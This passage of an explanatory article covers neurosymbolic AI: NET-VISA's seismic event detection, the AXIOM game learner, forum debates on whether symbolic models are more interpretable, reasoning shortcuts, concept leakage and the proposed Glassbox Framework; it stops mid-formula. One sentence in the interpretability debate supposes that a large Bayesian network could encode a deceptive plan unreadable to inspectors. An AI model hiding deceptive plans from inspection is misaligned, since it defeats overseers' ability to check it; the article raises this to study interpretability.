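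NET-VISA has kept its advantage in daily use. Over 13 months from July 2018, the older program's automatic list contained about 70% of the events in the reviewed bulletin and NET-VISA's contained 86%, so the share of missed events fell by more than half. About half of the events on each list still had no match in the bulletin. The effect on the bulletin itself was smaller, because analysts had already been finding many of the missing events by hand. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, compared periods of 1,200 days before and after the analysts began using it in January 2018. The bulletin contained 4.6% more events in the later period, or about seven more a day. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the older program listed slightly fewer events in the later period, which suggests that the Earth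 had not become more active.

For years the analysts reviewed the older program's list first and consulted NET-VISA afterwards. By September 2025, the data centre was adding NET-VISA's events to its standard lists, according to *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025). Development continues, and NET-VISA updates were among the topics for the June 2026 *Online Technical Meeting on SHI Software at the IDC*, held by CTBTO, the treaty's preparatory organisation.

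The explicit model also made it possible to check whether a secret test would be missed if it took place somewhere that never has earthquakes. The map of past events gives such places a low probability, but 0.1% of the probability is spread evenly over the Earth, so the map can never push any location below a thousandth of what it would get with no map. The evidence from the stations easily outweighs a reduction of that size. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2013, the event scored 821.5, after losing only 12.7 for its location.

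Readable numbers can still change. NET-VISA re-estimates many of its probabilities every week from recent data, so the ones an inspector approves may be different a week later. Shashkin and colleagues report that experts had a more practical worry, that a failed update could interrupt operations. Shashkin and colleagues therefore tried probabilities estimated from about ten years of data, which staff could leave unchanged for a year or longer. In a test of about eight weeks, agreement with the analysts' bulletin rose slightly, from 77% to 78%.

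### Learning games from pixels

Seismologists knew most of NET-VISA's structure before anyone wrote the program. *AXIOM* (2025), by contrast, describes a system that must find objects and their behaviour for itself. The company VERSES developed it with several universities. The system learns simple video games from pixels without any neural network, using four layers that each sort their data into clusters and describe every cluster with a few numbers.

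1. The first layer groups pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour, a width and a height.
2. The second sorts objects of similar colour and shape into types, so that what the system learns about one ball applies to all balls.
3. The third keeps a library of simple motions, such as free flight or a paddle moving left. Each motion predicts an object's next state from its current one by a linear formula, new state = D × old state + b.
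4. The fourth predicts which motion comes next and what reward follows, given the object's type and position, the nearest other object and the player's action.

The model starts small and adds a cluster when no existing one fits a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames, it also tests merges between clusters in the fourth layer and keeps only those that improve a score for predicting rewards and motions. Merging lets it generalise from single events. For example, if it has lost points each time a ball hit the bottom of the screen in a few places, it can predict that a hit anywhere along the bottom edge will lose points. It chooses actions by simulating many possible futures and selecting for those likely to bring reward or new information.

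AXIOM's developers compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural systems known for learning from little data, on ten games the developers had designed. Each system played 10,000 steps, and the figures below are average total rewards over ten runs. For the last column, engineers gave AXIOM the distance within which two objects can affect each other, set separately for each game.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM with distance set by hand |
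|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −76 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −38 |

AXIOM has the highest average in six games, ties for first in two and comes last in Cross and Drive, although the paper's text describes it as better or on par in every game. Its lead in Impact is well within the variation between runs. With the distance set by hand, AXIOM beats both neural systems in all ten games. This result supports using models that accept expert knowledge, but an expert has to supply the right value for every new game.

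AXIOM is also smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF. But planning adds at least 252 milliseconds, so AXIOM is slower overall than BBF.

These results measure how quickly the systems learn, and 10,000 steps is very few. The developers confirmed that the neural systems improve with more practice in the games where they had done no better than chance. The games also suit AXIOM's assumptions, because they all consist of separate objects that move smoothly and occasionally collide.

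An experiment with altered games shows why readable parts are useful. Halfway through a run, the developers changed the shape or colour of every object. New shapes did little harm, but new colours made the system treat familiar objects as new types, and its score dropped until it relearned their behaviour. The developers knew which variables held colour, so they could restore its performance by having it identify objects by shape alone while it matched old types to new colours. With a network of unlabelled weights, they would first have had to find where it stored colour.

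### Photographs and free text

AXIOM's developers drew their games with single-colour shapes to make the objects easy to find, and they leave Atari games and Minecraft to future work. A street scene is much harder because AXIOM's first layer treats each blob of roughly one colour as an object. A pedestrian in a red jacket and blue jeans would probably become two objects, and one in grey might merge with the road. NET-VISA avoids the equivalent problem because other software first turns the raw waveforms into arrivals.

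Symbolic models trail neural networks most in language. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 for conversation, translation and programming all rely on large neural networks, and no symbolic model comes close to them on open-ended text. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write common sense down as explicit rules, never became competitive with systems that learned from data.

A symbolic model would have to be much larger than NET-VISA or AXIOM to compete on these tasks, and it would have to learn most of its contents because nobody could write them all by hand. People have disagreed for several years about whether such a model would still be readable.

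### Whether names do any work

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth published *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* on the online forum LessWrong. Wentworth starts from a small network of the kind Judea Pearl made famous. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth argues that this network looks easy to understand mostly because of its labels.

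The mathematics of a Bayesian network doesn't depend on its labels. Replacing "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings would leave every probability the same, and a similar graph could describe how exercise and room temperature affect sleep. Wentworth holds that interpretability means connecting what is inside a model to things in the world. For a neural network, that might mean finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees and to nothing else. For a Bayesian network, it means finding out what a node tracks without relying on its label. Wentworth sees these as the same problem and thinks we are no better at solving it for nodes than for neurons, which at least have no labels that could mislead us.

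If an engineer renames the braking network's pedestrian variable "x7", the vehicle still brakes in exactly the same cases. Engineers have to test on real scenes whether the variable tracks pedestrians, whatever its name. This matters in practice because, in some measured cases, a learned variable did not match its name.

An inspector can do much with a Bayesian network without meaningful variable names. Proofs about braking decisions and sensitivity analysis work just as well when a variable is called x7. The inspector needs meaningful names to judge whether a rule or a table entry is sensible. Wentworth's argument therefore undermines the claim that anyone can see what a node means, but it doesn't affect proofs about the model itself.

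### Whether a graph limits what a system can compute

One commenter on Wentworth's essay accepted that a large mass of Bayesian nodes would be hard to read but still preferred it to a neural network. A system based on a Bayesian network produces its answers through a known inference algorithm, which combines many local constraints, while a neural network may do almost any kind of computation with its weights. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on some enormous graph, they would count that as great progress even if they could not read the graph. Someone who builds a Bayesian network knows from the start that it works this way.

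A reply in the thread partly agreed, but pointed out that the two structures are alike, since both are circuits in which each part depends on only a few others. They differ in the inference algorithm. This difference is real, because an inspector can check the structure of a probabilistic circuit but has no comparable test for an ordinary trained network.

A Bayesian network whose tables contain only zeros and ones can represent any logic circuit, so a large enough network could encode a deceptive plan. Knowing the inference algorithm tells us how the system combines its beliefs, but little about what those beliefs are if nobody can read them.

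Other commenters thought deep learning models are hard to read because they are learned. An engineer could in principle choose the meaning of every neuron in advance and set the weights to match, and the resulting network would be readable. On this view, people find Bayesian networks clearer mainly because people usually design them. The counter-argument in the same discussion was that a fair comparison requires models that solve the same problems. No one can hand-code a model that does what deep learning does, so a symbolic competitor would need a machine-generated structure, and its variables would have no names.

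### Structure that people can read without names

A commenter who works on probabilistic programming replied that readability has two parts. Naming readability means that each variable has an informative name. Structural readability means that someone can tell what role a component plays from its form and its place in the model. A learned model can have structural readability without informative names if its designers choose the building blocks and the machine only arranges them.

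In programs that describe a series of measurements over time, the designers supply pieces such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change, along with rules for combining them, and the machine searches for a combination that fits the data. Because the designers supplied the pieces, no one has to name anything in the resulting program. An analyst can find out whether sales follow a yearly pattern by looking for a repeating cycle and reading off its length. Lake and colleagues' 2015 model of handwritten characters is readable in a similar way, since it describes each character by a small program whose form people can follow.

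AXIOM is readable in this way too. It doesn't label objects as balls or paddles, but a person can look up an object type's colour, size and usual motion and recognise it at once. This works because the designers decided in advance that every object would have a position, a colour and a size. The paper lists this as a limitation, because the system did not discover these assumptions itself.

The researcher also expected language models to help with the missing names, since they can already suggest informative variable names for code that has lost them. A suggested name would still be only a guess about grounding, which someone would need to test.

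The same commenter thought readability might reduce performance on low-level visual patterns but not on how parts form an object, such as how legs, a seat and a back make a chair. AXIOM's results are consistent with this. The system does well when the hard part is how objects move and interact, and its developers had made the visual part easy.

### Models too large for any one reader

In the discussion, the writer Gwern proposed a pessimistic rule: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." The probabilistic-programming researcher responded with examples of large symbolic models that people use every day. The game engine Unity simulates a configurable physical world, Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates the spread of a disease through populations. No one person understands all of Unity, but its programmers can find the part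 responsible for a collision and explain why it behaves as it does.

These examples refute Gwern's rule as stated, and so does NET-VISA. Many of its random variables are copies of the same few kinds. With 14 types of wave and about 120 stations, it needs up to 1,680 detection models, all using the same formula with different weights, so a reader who understands one understands the form of the rest. How hard a model is to read therefore depends more on the number of distinct rules than on the number of variables.

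However, people wrote each part of these systems for a purpose, usually with documentation and tests, and many parts express laws of physics that can be stated briefly. Unity contains rules for how a solid object falls but no general knowledge of cats, so a game's designers have to add it. Facts about everyday life cannot be stated as compactly as the laws of optics.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with the main point of Wentworth's essay in a review of it, but finds the title too strong. Suppose a probabilistic program needs M unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program is still smaller, but people couldn't understand either one. Byrnes thinks M will generally be smaller than N. He also expects that a probabilistic model capable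 of general intelligence would have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data, and would look nothing like today's small examples.

Another commenter doubts even the smaller M, arguing that flexible probabilistic programs usually need about as many parameters as neural networks. On this view, they need far fewer only when people understand the process well, as in physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn. AXIOM, which has 4 to 1,400 times fewer parameters than the neural models it was compared with, fits the first case, and Rudin's three rules about reoffending may well fit the second. Neither is much evidence of how large a symbolic model of ordinary language would have to be.

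The researcher and a sceptic in the thread both thought a learned program would be more readable than a neural network of equal ability, but they drew opposite lessons from this. The sceptic said that probabilistic models would leave us in serious trouble and that neural networks would be worse. A model of everything from the colour of tyres to strategies for proving theorems might be a billion times more complicated than one of handwriting. The sceptic also doubted that anyone could put English labels on the intuitions a great physicist uses in mathematics.

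### Whether the difficulty comes from the matrices or the world

Critics of deep learning often complain about "giant inscrutable matrices", the large grids of numbers that hold a network's weights. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn defends them in a forum essay, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). 1a3orn expects that any model that matched GPT-4 at predicting human text would be just as hard to read at first, whatever its form, because it would have to represent nearly everything people write about.

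The essay adds that the known alternatives are worse. Brains, like neural networks, consist of vast numbers of simple connected units, and decades of work on other designs have not produced general intelligence. If intelligence needs many such units, matrices are the most convenient version to study. Researchers can copy a network, stop it at any step and read every number exactly, which they cannot do with living neurons or analogue chips. They have found artificial neurons that respond to ideas as abstract as Catholicism, and have changed a language model's weights so that its answers place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

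The argument about the subject matter seems right, and a theorem by Shane Legg, which a participant cited in a later debate, supports it. The theorem implies that a program able to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. But the argument and the theorem limit only how small a model can be, not how well its contents can be organised. A reader of an enormous encyclopaedia can still find the article on bridges and correct it without changing the one on bees. The historical argument is weaker, because the failure of earlier designs shows only that nobody has found a good alternative yet.

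That later debate, on LessWrong in August 2025, was about whether AI was always bound to be inscrutable. It began with the observation that programmers were never going to write facts like "tyres are usually black" into the source code of a general intelligence, so a learning algorithm would have to discover them. The algorithm might be short and clear, but so was GPT-3's training procedure, and that did not make GPT-3 readable.

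Some participants accepted this and proposed narrower goals. One suggested that designers could fix the format in which a system stores its concepts, so that people could inspect any one of a billion entries even if they could never read them all. Another would accept an opaque model of the world as long as the system's values were readable. A third compared the problem to computer security, where engineers can prove properties of software if they restrict how they write it, but can rarely prove anything about an arbitrary existing program. Others thought the matter was already settled, because statistical learning had outperformed systems of explicit rules in one field after another.

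*Research Agenda* (2025), a proposal for building world models that people can read, argues more directly against the pessimists. It holds that an advanced world model need not be a mess, because each person's own model of the world is readable to the mind that contains it. It attributes the poor record of combined neural and symbolic methods to how they learn. The comparison with the mind is not very reassuring, because people cannot read much of their own model. They recognise a friend's face instantly, for example, but cannot write down how. One commenter objected that the plan seems to need a near-complete solution to program induction, which means automatically finding a program that explains given data.

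### Small hand-built models and large learned ones

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different models in mind. Whether people or a machine chose the structure matters, and so does how much of the world the model has to cover.

| Kind of model | Examples | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with few variables | Braking network, CORELS rules | People can read every part; names still need testing |
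| Large, written by people | NET-VISA, Unity | Useful and readable in parts, where the subject follows known rules |
| Learned within a structure people designed | AXIOM, handwriting programs | Readable structure without names, in narrow domains |
| Large, learned, covering most of the world | None in symbolic form | Only arguments so far |

All the performance results that favour symbolic models belong to the first three rows, while Byrnes and 1a3orn are discussing the fourth. NET-VISA's success is thus weak evidence that a general-purpose symbolic system would be readable. Nor does the failure of hand-written common sense count for much against a symbolic model with a limited job. Wentworth's point about names applies to all four rows, but it matters more in practice as models get larger. Engineers can test what one pedestrian variable responds to on thousands of labelled scenes. With a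 billion variables, they could test only a small fraction, and would first have to work out what each of those was supposed to mean.

Because a braking system doesn't need a model of the whole world, its designers can limit the symbolic part to a few dozen hand-chosen variables and leave a neural network detector to recognise people in jackets, on scooters and in the rain. The symbolic part then stays readable in any traffic or weather, but the meaning of its most important variable depends on the detector, which nobody can read.

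## Neural networks that turn raw input into variables

So far, the camera detector in the braking example has given a yes or no. A graded score carries more information, since a person ten metres ahead scores higher than a vague shape behind a parked van. But engineers have to work out what the score means before they can enter it as soft evidence.

### From a score to soft evidence

The conversion takes five steps.

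1. The camera supplies an image as a grid of pixel values.
2. The detector turns the image into a raw number, say 2.2, and the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts it into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.90.
3. Engineers calibrate the score, so that 90% of the images that score 0.9 really do contain a pedestrian.
4. They remove the effect of how common pedestrians were in the data, which leaves a likelihood ratio.
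5. The Bayesian network combines this ratio with its own tables and the radar report to get the posterior.

Calibration requires labelled images not used in training. Engineers group these by score and count how many in each group contain a pedestrian. If only 70% of the images that score about 0.9 contain one, the detector is overconfident, as neural networks often are. Engineers often correct this by dividing every raw number by the same constant. For example, dividing 2.2 by 2.6 gives 0.85, which the formula turns into a score of 0.70.

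A calibrated score of 0.9 is still not a likelihood. It is the probability of a pedestrian given the image, on roads where pedestrians are as common as in the calibration data. The Bayesian network needs the reverse, which is how much more probable such an image is with a pedestrian than without one. Its own table already covers how common pedestrians are. By Bayes' rule,

likelihood ratio = s / (1 − s) × (1 − f) / f

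where s is the calibrated score and f is the fraction of calibration images that contain a pedestrian. If calibration used the same mix of images as training, f is simply the class frequency in training. The table applies the formula to a score of 0.9, on roads where a pedestrian is present 1% of the time.

| Pedestrians in the data | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from the camera alone | Posterior with a silent radar |
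|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 20% | 36 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 891 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

If the braking threshold is 0.03 and the radar detects nothing, the vehicle brakes in the last two rows but not in the first, although the detector's score is the same. Entering 0.9 and 0.1 directly as likelihoods gives a ratio of 9, which is right only if half the images contained pedestrians. If pedestrians appeared in 1% of the images, as they do on the road, this mistake counts their rarity twice and cuts the posterior from 0.90 to 0.08.

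The formula assumes that pedestrians and empty roads look the same in the data as on the road, and that only their proportions differ. This assumption fails in fog. Engineers must also avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly. Ten consecutive frames are almost the same photograph, but a network that treats them as independent would multiply ten ratios of 9 and get about 3.5 billion. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes more generally that the meaning of a network's outputs determines how a symbolic component may combine them. For example, multiplying 0.7 by 0.2 gives the probability of both events only if they are independent.

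### Training on the final answer alone

Calibration requires labels for the variable itself, and labelling every variable in every image is expensive. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, therefore often label only the final answer and train the network through the symbolic part. *DeepProbLog* (2018), a well-known example, adds neural networks to a probabilistic logic programming language.

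The standard test is digit addition, in which the system receives two images of handwritten digits and must give their sum. A neural network assigns each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and a one-line rule adds the digits. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) explains that the digit classifier is not trained separately, because the training data label each pair of images only with its sum.

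Suppose the images show a 3 and a 2, and the label is 5. Early in training, the network might give the first image a 0.6 probability of being a 3 and 0.4 of being an 8, and the second 0.7 of being a 2 and 0.3 of being a 7. Of the four possible pairs, only 3 and 2 add up to 5, so the system gives the correct sum a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Training changes the weights to raise this number, which moves the network towards 3 for the first image and 2 for the second. When several pairs fit the label, each influences the change in proportion to its probability.

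Adding up all the pairs can take a long time when there are many variables. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepProbLog deals with this by compiling the rule into a probabilistic circuit, the same structure that speeds up inference in a Bayesian network. *DeepProofLog* (2025) describes a later system that can add numbers with many digits column by column, passing on only the probabilities of a carry.

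A classifier can learn to recognize digits from training labels that give only the sum of each pair. If the training data include every pair of digits and the same classifier handles each image separately, only the correct assignment of values to digits fits all the labels. For example, a pair of threes has the label 6, and the classifier must give both images the same value, so that value has to be 3.

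### Right answers from wrong variables

With less complete data, the network can get every sum right and still misread the digits. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives accurate answers that obey its rules but assigns the wrong concepts to its inputs. In this field, a "concept" is a variable between the raw input and the answer.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example with the digits 0 to 3. Each training pair contains either a 0 and a 3 or a 1 and a 2, so every label is 3.

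| | Intended reading | 1 and 2 swapped | All four changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Image of 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Image of 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Image of 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pair 0 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training pair 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New pair 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Eight one-to-one readings fit the training labels, and nothing in the data favours the intended one. A wrong reading shows up only when the system is given a new pair, such as 1 and 3. Labelling one image as a 1 leaves two readings, because 0 and 3 can still be swapped. (The paper gives four, which is the count when two digits may share a value.) Labelling a 0 or a 3 as well leaves only the intended reading.

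Engineers can look for this problem before they train anything. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a set of rules and labels allows only the intended reading. Deciding this is coNP-complete, so the check may be slow for large problems. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows.

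Shortcuts are more serious in driving. Suppose the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the training labels record only whether to stop. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights still predicts every label correctly, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. Marconato and colleagues give the example of reusing this network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would mistake people in the road for red lights and drive on.

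This confusion also undermines verification. A proof that the vehicle stops whenever the pedestrian variable is true remains valid, but the variable no longer tracks pedestrians. Ordinary training can produce variables with the wrong meaning, so the philosophical argument that names in a model guarantee nothing also matters in practice.

### How often concepts go wrong

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, measured the problem on four tasks. They scored concepts by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed concepts and false detections. The last column shows the network's results when it had labels for every concept.

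| Task | Correct final answers | F1, earlier methods | F1, new method | F1, all concepts labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | about 99%, but 53% for one method | 0.21–0.27 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Digit addition, four training pairs | 100% | 0.27–0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Three-bit logic | 100% | 0.52–0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Stop or go from dashcam images | 77% | 0.28–0.33 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

In the first row, the network can swap the left and right digits without changing the sums. The second row uses the digits 0 to 4 and trains on the pairs 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. A network can get all four sums right while reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

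Song and Hoehndorf's method adds expert knowledge as penalties. If a rule is that a traffic light is never red and green at once, for example, the penalty makes that combination less probable. A strict version of the rule would give it a probability of zero, so a single wrong rule could exclude a real situation. The largest gain was in full digit addition and came from a digit-order rule that the researchers had tailored to the task.

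In the driving test, even full labels gave an F1 of only 0.46, so shortcuts explain only part of the poor result. The new method's probabilities for the driving concepts were also poorly calibrated. On average, they differed from the observed frequencies by 0.35, compared with 0.13 when all concepts had labels. A Bayesian network that used these probabilities as soft evidence without correction would produce confident conclusions from poor evidence.

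### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but in the worst case this means labelling every combination of them. The method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) needs far fewer labels. Its network compares each input with a prototype of each concept, which is the average of a few labelled examples, and favours the concept with the nearest prototype. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's F1 rose from 4% to 96% on a task with even and odd digits and from 25% to 94% on one with geometric patterns. The method relies on examples of the same concept lying close together in the network's internal representation, which is less likely for street scenes than for digits.

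Engineers can also reduce the number of possible shortcuts by restricting the network. For example, when the label indicates whether two bits differ, a network that processes both bits together has 15 possible shortcuts, while one that applies the same classifier to each bit has only one, which swaps 0 and 1. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, also found that the way engineers connect a network to its rules matters a great deal.

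A second task that uses the same concepts also helps, although it may leave some shortcuts. In the four-digit case, adding labels for which digit is larger would rule out swapping 1 and 2, but not the reading in which all four digits change.

A method called BEARS tries to reveal any shortcuts that remain. It trains several networks to reach the right answers through different concepts, then averages their outputs. The networks might all agree about green lights but disagree about which images show pedestrians and which show red lights, so the average is uncertain about the concepts that the labels don't settle. In Song and Hoehndorf's driving test, using three networks instead of one reduced the calibration error from 0.33 to 0.18, which means the system's confidence in its concepts matched its accuracy more closely. However, its F1 score for recognising those concepts fell from 0.33 to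 0.29.

Marconato and colleagues list four remedies tested on the driving data, including labelling concepts, and none removed every shortcut. They consider finding an effective remedy that needs few labels an open problem. The braking vehicle has only one variable that depends on a neural network, so its manufacturer can afford to label pedestrians directly. Labelling would cost much more for a system with hundreds of learned variables.

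### Extra information behind a concept's name

Even with direct labels, a variable may also encode information unrelated to its name. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it in concept-bottleneck models. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes these models as a concept encoder, which turns the input into scores for named concepts, followed by a classifier head, which predicts the answer from those scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

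Leakage is possible because a score can carry more information than a yes or no. For example, a model could give "young" a score of 0.91 for young people in one team's shirt and 0.94 for other young people. A reader would take both as "yes", but a head trained together with the encoder can learn to use the difference. The concept can therefore be accurate while the explanation based on it is wrong. Leakage also makes it harder to correct the model by hand, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), since changing the score for "young" may also change the hidden information.

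One measure of leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the final answer than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.05 for a standard concept-bottleneck model and about 0.10 for two variants, from one training run each. A fourth model scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score can mean that the concepts played no part in the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a different measure but tests it mainly on synthetic data.

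Passing on only a yes or no closes most of this channel, but it also discards the graded information that soft evidence is meant to keep. Strict limits can also reduce accuracy. Some models let the head use parts of the image that no concept describes, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this bypass can make their answers much worse.

Leakage does harm only when a later stage can use the hidden information, so a Bayesian network with fixed tables is less exposed to it. The braking network uses the camera score only as evidence about pedestrians and cannot decode anything else from it. This protection weakens if engineers train the detector and the tables together.

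### The Glassbox Framework

Language models can turn documents into variables, as the camera detector does with images. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes the Glassbox Framework, an architecture in which a language model extracts facts from text, a Bayesian network reasons with them and a language model reports the result. Leonelli says that the system has not been built, and illustrates it with an invented case.

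The proposal is for decisions that people have a right to challenge, such as those about benefits or bail. An after-the-fact explanation only approximates a black box, so someone who disputes it is disputing the approximation. With a Bayesian network, an applicant could dispute a particular variable, arrow or piece of evidence that the system used.

The framework has three layers. In the governance layer, experts, legal authorities or auditors choose the variables, arrows and starting probabilities, and decide who may change them. The inference layer contains the language models and the Bayesian network. The accountability layer makes a record of each decision available for audits and appeals, and repeated problems in these records can lead the governing body to revise the network.

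Leonelli's example is an application for a benefit. In the Bayesian network, eligibility depends on four conditions, and an arrow also runs from employment to income because the two are related. On its first reading, the language model rates unemployment as very likely but also finds weak signs of a regular income. The network flags this combination as improbable. The system then has the language model reread only the income evidence, such as bank statements and freelance contracts, and this time it finds no income.

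| Variable | Language model's reading | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Unemployed, high confidence | 0.91 |
| Income | Unclear at first, then none received | 0.83 |
| Residency | Confirmed resident | 0.97 |
| Contributions | 18 months confirmed | 0.88 |
| Eligibility | Inferred by the Bayesian network | 0.87 |

A record like this lets a reader find problems that a fluent written decision could hide. If the law required all four conditions, the probability of eligibility could not exceed 0.83, the probability of the least certain condition. The figure of 0.87 makes sense only if applicants can sometimes qualify without meeting every condition. The numbers are invented, but an auditor could raise the same objection to a real decision.

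The re-query loop continues until the readings fit together or the conflict cannot be resolved. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has defined when the readings fit well enough to stop. The loop also risks bias, because it runs only when the facts are surprising. An unemployed applicant with real freelance income is unusual, and repeated questions could push the language model towards the more typical answer. The second reading uses the same file as the first, so the network should not count it as independent evidence.

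Another difficulty is choosing which part of a large network to use. If this choice were based on the language model's first reading, a mistake in that reading could remove the variables needed to detect it. Leonelli's answer is to always start with a core set, such as employment, income, residency and contributions, and to drop other variables only when, according to the network, they cannot affect the result.

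### What the framework leaves open

The first of five open problems Leonelli lists is matching words to variables. Employment status may appear in a file as a direct statement, a denial or a hint in the financial records, and the same phrase may refer to different variables in different documents. A language model that consistently misses the relevant wording could even make a condition look more probable when the evidence for it is absent, and the Bayesian network's structure would not reveal the error.

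Turning a language model's confidence into soft evidence is also unsolved. Leonelli argues against entering the facts the model extracts as certain, because the network would then treat every reading error as fact. If they were entered as likelihood ratios instead, the rest of the evidence could outweigh a doubtful reading. But a language model's internal probabilities are about the next piece of text, not whether someone is unemployed, and Leonelli knows of no established way to convert one into the other.

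For a fixed set of questions, engineers could avoid this conversion by treating the language model as another sensor. If it reports "unemployed" for 90% of unemployed applicants and 6% of the others in a set of labelled files, the likelihood ratio for that report is 15, regardless of the model's stated confidence. This method requires labelled files for every variable and works only for documents similar to those files, but it gives the inspector the same kind of table as for the camera.

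The other three problems concern the network itself. A network learned from past decisions may reproduce officials' habits instead of the law. Institutions need procedures for settling disagreements between experts and handling challenges from the public. It is also unclear how much of a network for benefits could be reused in medicine or criminal law. Leonelli warns that a badly specified network would produce coherent but wrong records, and that people might trust them more than a language model's unsupported answer.

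The final step needs checking too, because the language model that writes the decision could misstate the network's result. Software could at least compare the stated outcome and probabilities with the record.

*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) tests a similar division of labour in planning. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, identifies objects, their relations and the goal for a symbolic planner. With Google's Gemini models, the system succeeded more often than an earlier one, VILAIN, in all three domains of a benchmark with real images, even when VILAIN had two retries. Identifying the goal was the step where results varied most between models and domains. The planner works with facts that are either true or false, so these tests do not cover converting a language model's confidence into soft evidence.

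## Neural networks that speed up or replace inference

Once a system's variables have values, the system still has to compute what follows from them under its symbolic model. Exact inference in a model of a whole street can take far too long, but a trained network can suggest likely arrangements of people, vehicles and posters in milliseconds.

In some designs, an exact rule corrects or checks the network's output. In others, that output is the final answer, and nobody can compute the exact one. A bad network does much less harm in the first kind of design, although more than the mathematics seems to imply.

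### Proposals and importance weights

Let p(x) be the posterior probability of a scene x, and q(x) the probability that the network proposes it. Any average over the posterior is also a weighted average over proposals:

Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

To get the probability of a pedestrian, we set h to 1 for scenes that contain one and to 0 for the rest. We can then draw scenes from the network instead of the posterior, as long as we give each one the importance weight p(x)/q(x). A scene that is twice as likely under the network as under the posterior gets a weight of one half.

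A program can usually compute p(x) only up to a constant. It can multiply table entries to get the joint probability of a scene and the readings, but the total probability of the readings is slow to compute. Programs usually leave this total out and divide by the sum of the weights instead. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) notes that this estimate is biased for a finite number of draws but converges to the right value.

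Suppose both sensors in the braking example raise an alarm, and a poorly trained network proposes a pedestrian only 60% of the time. The tables give a probability of 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.00855 for a pedestrian with both alarms and 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00099 for an empty road with both. If 600 of 1,000 draws contain a pedestrian, their total weight is 600 × 0.00855 / 0.6 = 8.55. The other 400 have a total weight of 400 × 0.00099 / 0.4 = 0.99. The pedestrian's share of the total weight is 8.55 / 9.54, or 0.90, which matches the exact posterior because dividing by the proposal probabilities cancels out the network's 60%.

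The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm corrects proposals in a different way. It keeps a current scene x, draws a new scene x′ from the network, and moves there with probability

min(1, p(x′) q(x | x′) / [p(x) q(x′ | x)])

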